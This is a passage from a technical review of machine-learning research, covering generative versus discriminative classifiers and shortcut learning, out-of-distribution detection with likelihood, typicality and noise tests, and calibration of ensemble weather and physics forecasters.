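Terner and colleagues describe naive Bayes as a sum of log likelihood ratios in which every weight is fixed at one. Their alternative, Smart Bayes, learns the weights by logistic regression. It could give "invoice" and "attached" a weight of one half each. The sum would then be ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 4 = ln 4, and the probability would return to 80%. Smart Bayes often made fewer errors than either naive Bayes or ordinary logistic regression.

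The theory of proper losses explains why learned weights help. Changing 94% to 80% would lower the log loss on the labels, and logistic regression is trained to minimize that loss. Naive Bayes instead fits the joint probability of words and labels under a false assumption, and its training never compares the 94% with how often such messages are spam.

### Classifying with image and text generators

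Modern generators do not assume that words or pixels are independent. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, turned them into classifiers. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture when given its label. Their procedure for classifying a new picture is:

1. Add random noise to the picture and keep a record of it.
2. Give the model the noisy picture with the first possible label, and measure the squared error of its estimate of the noise.
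3. Repeat step 2 with each of the other labels.
4. Start again with fresh noise, average the errors for each label over many rounds, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The average error stands in for −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly. A model that has learned what ducks look like should remove noise from a picture of a duck more accurately when given the label "duck" than when given "sparrow". If the classes are equally common, the most probable label under Bayes' rule is the one that makes the picture most likely.

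For text, Li and colleagues used an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. As in the channel method for film reviews, the class comes first, but here it is a special token. The log probabilities of the tokens that follow add up to log p(x|y).

An autoregressive model can learn that "attached" is likely after "invoice", so it need not count the same evidence twice. But small errors can still accumulate. If a model makes every token 1% too likely under "spam" compared with other mail, the odds of spam will be too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, after 100 tokens, and by a factor of about 145 after 500. A message whose correct probability of being spam is 50% would get 73% if it had 100 tokens and 99% if it had 500.

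### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in all data. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it will misclassify ducks on land.

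Average accuracy, like the average coverage of intervals, can be high even when a model fails on a small group. Researchers therefore group the test cases by label and shortcut feature (one group might be waterbirds on land) and report the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group.

Li and colleagues used four benchmarks besides Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, very few of whom are blond men. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW consists of satellite images and tests performance on the region where the model does worst, in a different period from the training images. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

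The standard discriminative classifier minimized average log loss. Two other baselines, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, use one model to find examples on which a shortcut fails and give these more weight when training a second. A fourth baseline balances the classes in the training data. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data like the training data, because developers rarely know in advance how the data will change.

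| Benchmark | Test after the change | Standard classifier: familiar data / after the change | Best of the four baselines: after the change | Generative classifier: familiar data / after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon | New hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
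| FMoW | Worst region, different period | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best after the data changed on all five benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. On CelebA it beat the class-balanced baseline by only half a percentage point. On CivilComments it beat the standard classifier by 8 points in the worst group but scored almost 11 points lower on familiar data.

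The image comparisons were also not perfectly matched. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the smallest discriminative network, although larger discriminative networks did little or no better. The diffusion models also worked on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other images. Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression computed from each benchmark's own images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds then fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice the best baseline, and accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon rose to 93.8%.

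### Changing only the training loss

CivilComments allowed a stricter test. Li and colleagues trained the same autoregressive network, with the same number of parameters, in three ways:

| What the network learned | Accuracy on familiar data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label given the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

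Worst-group accuracy improved only when the network learned how the text depends on the label, and not when it just learned to predict the text. This rules out network size as the cause of the improvement, as well as the idea that any training on text produces better features.

The practical benefit is smaller than this test suggests. The standard discriminative classifier in the main comparison had a different architecture, which can process each word using the words both before and after it. It reached 53.3% accuracy in the worst group, so architecture seems to matter a great deal too. With balanced classes, it reached 58.1% in the worst group and kept 90.1% accuracy on familiar data. The generative classifier was about 3 points more accurate than this balanced version in the worst group, but about 10 points less accurate on familiar data.

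The treatment of class frequencies may also explain part of the trade-off. About one comment in nine in CivilComments is toxic. Li and colleagues' general formula multiplies p(x|y) by the class frequency p(y), but they describe the text classifier as picking the class with the highest p(x|y). If they left the frequencies out, the classifier treated toxic and harmless comments as equally common and so flagged more comments as toxic. That would raise accuracy on toxic comments and lower it on harmless ones, even if the network relied on shortcuts as much as before.

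Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gradient, which measures how strongly an example changes the parameters during training. Under log loss, an example's effect on a discriminative model's log odds is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Once a shortcut lets the model classify an example correctly with 99% confidence, the gap is 0.01, one fiftieth of what it was at 50%. The model then learns almost nothing more from that example and may memorize the examples where the shortcut fails.

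The measurements on CivilComments fit this account. In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient soon fell almost to zero, while the minority group's started high and eventually fell. In the generative model, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly during training, because a model can always assign a text a slightly higher probability.

But a lasting gradient cannot be the full explanation. The network that learned the text and then the label also had text left to predict throughout its training, and its worst-group accuracy was no better. The advantage seems to depend on the model continuing to learn how text and label are related.

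### When the reliable feature becomes noisy

Li and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which they could control each feature. The label is +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, so this feature alone is enough to identify the label almost perfectly. The shortcut feature is either +B or −B, and its sign matches the label in 90% of cases. Another 1,024 features are pure noise.

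They compared logistic regression with a generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class, with different means but the same variances and correlations. Overall accuracy was similar, but LDA was about equally accurate whether or not the shortcut matched the label. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave it considerable weight until trained on thousands.

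When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the core feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both overall and in the minority group, where the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

A calculation for unlimited data helps explain the reversal. LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. When the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, its weight is 2/0.15², or about 89. The shortcut has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or about 4.4/B, and it shifts the log odds by about 4.4 in either direction, which is small compared with 89. When the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight falls to 2/0.6², or about 5.6, and the shortcut can often outweigh it.

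The shortcut's sign is right nine times out of ten, so it should move the log odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. LDA moves them by 4.4, twice as much, because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution for a feature that takes only two values. Naive Bayes also overcounts evidence because of a false assumption about the inputs. Logistic regression does not assume a bell-shaped distribution and would learn the correct weight from unlimited data. It would then misclassify about 16% of the minority group and 2.5% of all cases, compared with 37% and 3.8% for LDA.

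With limited data, the better classifier depends on the problem. Li and colleagues trained LDA and logistic regression on 32 examples, varying the strength of the shortcut and the amount of noise in the irrelevant features. They plotted the results in what they call a generalization phase diagram. When there was a lot of noise, LDA usually did better on both familiar data and the minority group, because logistic regression fitted the noise. Logistic regression did better on both when there was little noise. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression often did better on familiar data and LDA on the minority group.

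The five benchmarks were assigned to regions of this diagram according to which classifier had already performed better on them. Developers therefore cannot yet use the diagram to choose a method for a new dataset. It is also hard to judge how strong the "shortcut" or the "noise" is in a collection of photographs.

### Contrary results

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that LDA and logistic regression differ in more than their objective. LDA computes its weights with an exact formula, and it benefits when the data are normally distributed, whereas logistic regression has to search for its weights step by step. They ran a similar artificial test with two small neural networks trained in the same way, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, called MADE, with 18,440.

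The discriminative network did better than MADE, both overall and in the worst group, at every amount of training data. MADE's performance fell almost to the level of guessing as Kasa and colleagues added irrelevant features, and more data did not fully solve its problems. A pair of small transformers gave similar results.

This is good evidence that a generative objective does not by itself prevent shortcut learning, but the result may be due as much to MADE's assumptions as to the objective. MADE models each feature with a single bell curve, given the class and the features before it. In this test, the shortcut feature forms two clusters within each class, one with 90% of the cases and one with 10%, which a single bell curve cannot represent. MADE's accuracy also barely changed when the core feature became more informative, which suggests that it modelled the data badly in general rather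 than being biased towards the shortcut.

Kasa and colleagues next used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite film reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Gen Z slang. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the reviews had the style paired with their verdict. In the test set, they assigned styles at random. GPT-2, used generatively, and BERT, a discriminative text model, both reached about 90% accuracy overall. In the worst group, BERT got about 27% right and GPT-2 almost none. Since the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, the experiment doesn't show that the objective alone caused the gap.

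The two research groups' results on CivilComments directly conflict. Both groups tested autoregressive models with the label placed either before the text (the generative method) or after it.

| Position of the label | Li and colleagues: overall / worst group | Kasa and colleagues, largest model trained from scratch: overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | 79.8% / 61.4% | 90.0% / 36.7% |
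| After the text | 91.7% / 35.4% | 92.1% / 54.0% |

One likely cause is how each group chose its final models. Li and colleagues used an accuracy measure that gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its frequency, so the rare toxic comments counted for little. They also ran their text experiments with only one random seed, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown.

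Their most dramatic result, a worst-group accuracy of zero for the smallest generative model, is probably not about shortcuts. The model's overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.833. A program that called every comment harmless would get the same three scores, so the model had apparently not learned to recognise toxic comments of any kind. The larger models did learn something, and BERT still had higher worst-group accuracy than generative models of similar size, with 42.2% against 36.7% for the largest models trained from scratch.

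An earlier paper, *Chroma-VAE*, found that generative models alone are not enough to prevent shortcut learning, and that they tend to store a shortcut in very little of their internal representation. It proposes confining the shortcut to a small part of that representation and training a second classifier on the rest.

Whether a classifier is generative also doesn't predict how it will respond to damaged text. In their 2025 experiments, Kasa and colleagues deleted random tokens until a classifier's F1 score had fallen by 10%. With 12 layers, the discriminative classifier reached that point when 51% of the tokens were gone. An autoregressive generative classifier reached it at 38%. A text diffusion model, also generative, reached it at 54%, probably because it had learned to restore missing words.

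### Calibration and cost

Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so their results do not show whether generative classifiers are better calibrated after the data change. Kasa and colleagues measured calibration in their 2025 experiments, but on data similar to the training data. For film reviews in five grades from very negative to very positive, the discriminative classifier was well calibrated at every size of training set. A masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and labels, matched it only when training data were plentiful. Across all their methods, larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones and were sometimes worse.

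The discriminative classifier may have had an advantage because its loss covered only the label. A generative classifier's loss also covers every word, so an error in the label's probability is a small part of the total.

Reusing a general-purpose generator as a classifier can give much worse probabilities. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, to assign labels without further training. Before correction, its scores typically had an expected calibration error between 0.4 and 0.7.

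A classifier's uncertainty can still be useful when its probabilities are wrong. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), accuracy on chest X-rays and skin lesion images rose as the researchers discarded the cases the model was most uncertain about. This shows that the model's uncertainty can help identify cases it is likely to get wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is calibrated.

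Classifying one image this way took 3.72 seconds on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. Li and colleagues ran their diffusion model 200 times per image on the two-class benchmarks, and the computation grows with the number of classes. They call the current amount of computation "impractically high".

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) reduced the computation needed by using an autoregressive image model that builds up a picture from coarse to fine. The first five levels of detail contain only 55 of a picture's 680 tokens but are enough to rule out most classes, so the full calculation is needed only for the few that remain. On a set of 100 classes, the method came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation. However, Chen and colleagues did not find the robustness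 to changes in the data that others had reported for diffusion classifiers.

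## Experiments: can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A classifier of cats, dogs and toads has no correct label for a picture of a bus, so the best response is to flag the picture and leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. It differs from classifying a duck on land, which has a correct label even if a classifier that relies on the background gets it wrong. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and its AUROC measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

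A generative model seems well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. The probabilities in a model of p(x) add up to one over all possible inputs, not over the labels for each input, so a model that gives most of its probability to pictures like its training data has little left for other pictures. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model to filter out inputs with a low p(x).

### Confidence far from the training data

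*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the confidence of a common kind of classifier cannot be relied on to reveal unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input.

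Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the top score and the others grows steadily. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so gaps of 1, 5 and 10 give 73%, 99.3% and 99.995%. In almost every direction, confidence approaches 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the model reaches a given confidence.

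Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped them to the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the clipped images.

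The classifier's confidence was more useful on real photographs. It averaged 95% on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 80% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.850. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the classifier to give low confidence on noise raised the AUROC to 0.981 without reducing accuracy, though it did not help with CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects.

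The problem comes from the architecture, not from learning p(y|x). Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fall to zero far from them. Trained on the same log loss, these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities there.

### When house numbers are likelier than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Bishop's idea with Glow, a flow model. A flow model is a reversible network that turns a picture x into an equal number of noise values z, and noise back into pictures. Because it is reversible, it can compute the density of a picture exactly:

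log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the picture.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 3.46 bits to encode each pixel value in new CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 2.39 bits in pictures of house numbers. This measure is called bits per dimension, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical picture of a house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

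Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not fix it. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Yet a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. If density is highest near the average, less varied data will have a higher likelihood. Consistent with this, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. The mathematical argument uses an approximation and a simplified version of Glow, so it is less certain for the other models.

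A second explanation is image complexity. The negative logarithm of p(x) is the length of a code for the picture, and simple pictures have short codes. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls so consistently as compressed file size rises that file size alone would detect unfamiliar pictures about as well, or as badly. Its remedy, as *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) describes it, is to subtract C(x), the number of bits a general compressor such as PNG needs:

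score = −log₂ p(x) − C(x)

Suppose a photograph of a horse takes 10,000 bits with the model and 14,000 with PNG, while one of a house number takes 7,000 and 8,000. The model saves 4,000 bits on the horse but only 1,000 on the house number, so the house number now gets the higher unfamiliarity score.

### The densest point is not a typical one

High density can also mislead even if the model is perfect. Consider 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The densest point is the origin, where every number is zero. But the squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, away. The standard deviation of this distance is about 0.7, so practically no sample comes near the origin.

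The reason is that probability equals density times volume. The density at the origin is e^500, or about 10^217, times that of a typical sample. But halving a ball's radius from 31.6 to 15.8 reduces its volume by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301, which far outweighs the higher density.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore uses the typical set, which consists of the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average. A typicality test flags a picture if its likelihood is unusually low or high. In the example, the test would reject the origin because the density there is too high.

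Researchers disagree about the extent to which typicality explains the failure. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute it to errors in the models' estimates of p(x). The two explanations are compatible in principle, since even a perfect model can assign its highest density to an atypical input, and a real model can also estimate the density incorrectly.

### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

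A point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 is about 31.6 from the origin, so it passes the typicality test even though its coordinates clearly don't look like random draws. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use this kind of departure from randomness as evidence that an input is unfamiliar. They run a flow model backwards to turn a picture into 3,072 noise values, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the picture is familiar and the model is good.

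They test two properties:

1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the values with a bell curve. It would catch the point with all coordinates equal to 1.
2. A second statistic measures how unevenly the values' power is spread across frequencies. It would catch genuine random draws that someone had sorted from smallest to largest, which still have the right distribution but are no longer independent.

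The method converts each statistic to a percentile among held-out familiar pictures and uses the higher percentile as the picture's score. A developer can then choose a threshold that gives false alarms on, say, 5% of familiar pictures, much as in conformal prediction. Choosing the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar pictures the test will catch.

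Bomatter and colleagues compared this test with other scores, using three training collections. The third is CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces. For the first three scores and the noise test, the results below come from the same trained flow models:

| Training data → unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood corrected for complexity | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
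| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Reversing the likelihood score would raise the first AUROC from 0.105 to 0.895, but it would lower the third from 0.980 to 0.020. The complexity correction improves detection for models trained on CIFAR-10 but worsens it for the others. Typicality fails when the unfamiliar pictures have middling likelihoods, as faces do for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

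The noise test did best on five of the six pairs and nearly tied on the other. The flow model stayed the same, so the improvement over likelihood from 0.105 to 0.946 must come from the test statistic. The test is still weak at telling faces from CIFAR-10 pictures. It also wrongly flags some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow model does not turn these backgrounds into proper noise.

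On the first pair, Hein and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 0.850, better than likelihood, typicality or the complexity correction. This is only a rough comparison because the experiments used different networks, but it does not support the idea that a generative model is automatically better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Do these methods answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's confidence or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favors one label over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of its classes. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, and its internal features for the two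 animals almost completely overlapped. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Larger classifiers also had trouble telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 of them on ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in a thousand categories, and on three collections of unfamiliar images. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar photographs that contained several objects often got low confidence.

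Their objection to p(x) is different. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar)

and a generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best detector flags high values. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A terrible model, with its mean far below zero, ranks high values as the least likely and reaches the best possible AUROC, about 0.92.

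Experiments also provide evidence of this conflict. Li, Lu and colleagues modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with a set of bell-shaped clusters. As they made the clusters fit the familiar data less well, detection steadily improved. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) found that partly trained copies of Glow usually detected unfamiliar pictures at least as well as fully trained ones. They scored each picture by how strongly it would change the model's parameters in a further training step, rather than by its likelihood.

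Density also depends on how one describes the data. If half of a collection consists of 1,000 equally common dog breeds and half of 10 equally common cat breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breeds would therefore assign every dog a much lower probability than every cat, while a model of species would assign them equal probabilities. Typicality similarly depends on what one measures. The origin is atypical in its distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates equals the expected value.

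Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) partially defend density in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, although they were not responding to this critique. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, the numerator of the ratio is constant, and ranking inputs by low density gives the best possible AUROC. They suggest that one could always transform the space to make this assumption true, but they leave the proof to future work. Their result still needs an assumption about the unfamiliar data, so it does not refute the objection, but it suggests looking for a better space than raw pixels.

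### Measuring likelihood on features

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet-1K pictures through a pretrained encoder, a network that reduces each picture to a list of features, for example 768 numbers. They then trained a diffusion model on these lists and used the model's likelihood to detect pictures from four other collections.

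With a ViT encoder trained on labelled pictures, the average AUROC was 0.952. Giving the diffusion model the encoder's predicted class raised it to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of the best of the nine rival methods that also used label information. By contrast, a diffusion model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

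Ding and colleagues also tried a method that needs no generative model. It measures the distance from a picture's features to those of nearby training examples. The table compares the two methods for six of the nine encoders:

| Encoder | Labels used to train the encoder? | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
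| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| BiT | Yes | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |

Changing the encoder made far more difference than changing the method. Nearest-neighbour distance did better than the diffusion model with seven of the nine encoders, though Ding and colleagues had chosen the number of neighbours that worked best. The encoder also mattered more than the method for tissue images, where the task was to detect tumours after training only on images without them. The diffusion model scored 0.894 and nearest neighbours 0.884 with an encoder pretrained on tissue, but 0.613 and 0.608 with one pretrained on everyday photographs.

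A detector can perform poorly even when its features are good. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features from a smaller encoder, ResNet-18. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.917 on clearly different pictures, close to the 0.930 of nearest neighbours. When 200 ImageNet classes were the familiar data, its AUROC was only 0.638, compared with 0.932 for nearest neighbours. Even a single bell-shaped distribution did better, at 0.772, so the diffusion model had probably not learned the density well. Ding and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models of DINOv2 features were better detectors, the opposite of what Li, Lu and colleagues found with theirs.

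Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. The ViT encoder was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than ImageNet-1K. Li, Lu and colleagues found that detection improved sharply when an encoder's pretraining data included the kinds of pictures the detector was supposed to flag. A detector that scores well in such a test may do less well on objects that are also new to the encoder.

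In these tests, the representation and the test statistic mattered more than whether a model had a generative objective. Nearest neighbours could detect unfamiliar pictures without a generative model, and the same flow model could be a very poor detector or a good one, depending on the statistic. One advantage of a flow model is that it turns familiar pictures into noise with a known distribution, so a developer can test a single new picture against that distribution.

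## Error margins in forecasts of weather and other physical systems

A forecast can be wrong even when its input is ordinary, so users also need to know how large the error might be. Weather is useful for studying error margins because forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes at thousands of places. Researchers have also built several kinds of model for the same forecasts and can compare how well each represents uncertainty.

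### Three ways to build a forecaster

The simplest design is trained to minimize squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible futures and gives no error margin. Averaging also blurs the forecast map. If a storm could strike either of two valleys, the average shows moderate rain in both. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI model built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model trained on squared error lost small-scale detail over a ten-day forecast, while those trained to produce many possible forecasts kept it.

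Diffusion models such as GenCast instead draw a possible future at random. Flow matching is a closely related method that developers train as follows:

1. Take a true future state and an array of random noise.
2. Mix the two in a random proportion.
3. Give the network the mixture, the proportion and the current state, and train it to predict the difference between the future state and the noise.

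To make a forecast, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in many small steps. Training also uses squared error, but the network averages over directions at each step rather than over finished forecasts, so the forecasts can stay sharp. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble.

Another design feeds random numbers into an ordinary forecasting network, which produces a complete forecast in a single pass. During training, developers run the network several times from the same starting state with different random numbers and score the forecasts together, usually with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

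| Design | Training loss | One run produces | Source of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | Squared error | The average future | None, unless developers add one |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Squared error on noise or direction | One possible future, after many steps | Spread of repeated runs |
| Noise-fed ensemble | CRPS | One possible future, in one step | Spread of repeated runs |

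Noise-fed ensembles, diffusion models and flow matching models all output samples of whole weather fields, so all three are generative in that sense, though many researchers use the term only for diffusion and flow matching. Noise-fed ensembles differ from the other two in their training loss and in how much computation each sample takes.

### Scoring an ensemble

The CRPS compares a forecast distribution with a single outcome y:

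CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference between the two is the Brier score of a yes/no forecast, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is proper.

For an ensemble with M members x₁ to x_M, the integral becomes

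CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second lowers the score when the members differ. Lower scores are better. In the town that is equally likely to get no rain or 40 mm, a single forecast of 20 mm scores 20 whatever happens, while an ensemble with one member at 0 and one at 40 scores 20 − 10 = 10. In the town that is certain to get 20 mm, the single forecast scores 0 and the ensemble still scores 10. Spread therefore improves the score only where the outcome is uncertain.

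Training ensembles are small because every member requires computation, and the formula subtracts too little for spread when the ensemble is small. Suppose a model draws two members at random from the correct distribution for the uncertain town. They will be equal half the time, and the average score will be 15, although the full distribution scores 10. The "fair" CRPS replaces 2M² with 2M(M − 1), which lowers the average to 10. However, if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

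Developers usually compute the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) separately at each location and average the results. This average does not measure whether an ensemble correctly represents how conditions at different locations are related. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of two valleys, each with a 50% chance. In one ensemble, every member has a storm in exactly one valley, with half the members assigned to each. In another, each valley has a storm in half the members, but independently of the other valley, so some members have two storms and some have none. Both ensembles get the same average CRPS. Diffusion and flow matching aim to reproduce the joint distribution of all locations.

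A common check on an ensemble's margins is the spread-skill ratio:

spread-skill ratio = standard deviation of the members / root-mean-square error of their average

In a well-calibrated ensemble, the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. A ratio of 0.5 means that the members differ from one another only half as much as they should, given how wrong their average is. The ratio can also be 1 when the margins are poor, for example too wide in some places and too narrow in others, so it is better to measure coverage as well.

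### A matched test on four simulated systems

*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared flow matching with CRPS-trained ensembles on four simulated systems: a swirling fluid with diffusion, rising smoke, two reacting chemicals that form patterns, and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser. Each simulation used a 64-by-64 grid, and most training sets contained 200 runs. Both forecasting networks used the same type of architecture, had about 80 million parameters and were trained for up to 94 hours of processor time. The flow-matching model worked on a compressed version of each field, as is common for large problems, while the CRPS-trained ensemble worked on the original grid.

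The models predicted the next four steps of a simulation from its current state. Greenbury and colleagues checked how often the true values fell inside intervals with stated coverage from 5% to 95%. Coverage error in the table is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, so 0.24 means a gap of 24 percentage points.

| System | Coverage error: CRPS-trained | Coverage error: flow matching | Spread-skill ratio: CRPS-trained | Spread-skill ratio: flow matching |
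|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Rising smoke | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The CRPS-trained ensemble had much better coverage on the smoke and the quantum fluid, and flow matching was slightly better on the other two. Retraining with a different random seed or new training data gave similar results. The average forecasts of the two designs were about equally accurate, but a flow-matching sample took around 45 times as long to produce.

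The smoke results also show why the spread-skill ratio is not enough to judge calibration. The CRPS-trained ensemble had a ratio of 1.16, which suggests too much spread, yet its intervals were too narrow. This can happen because the ratio uses squared values, so a few places with very large spread can outweigh many places with too little.

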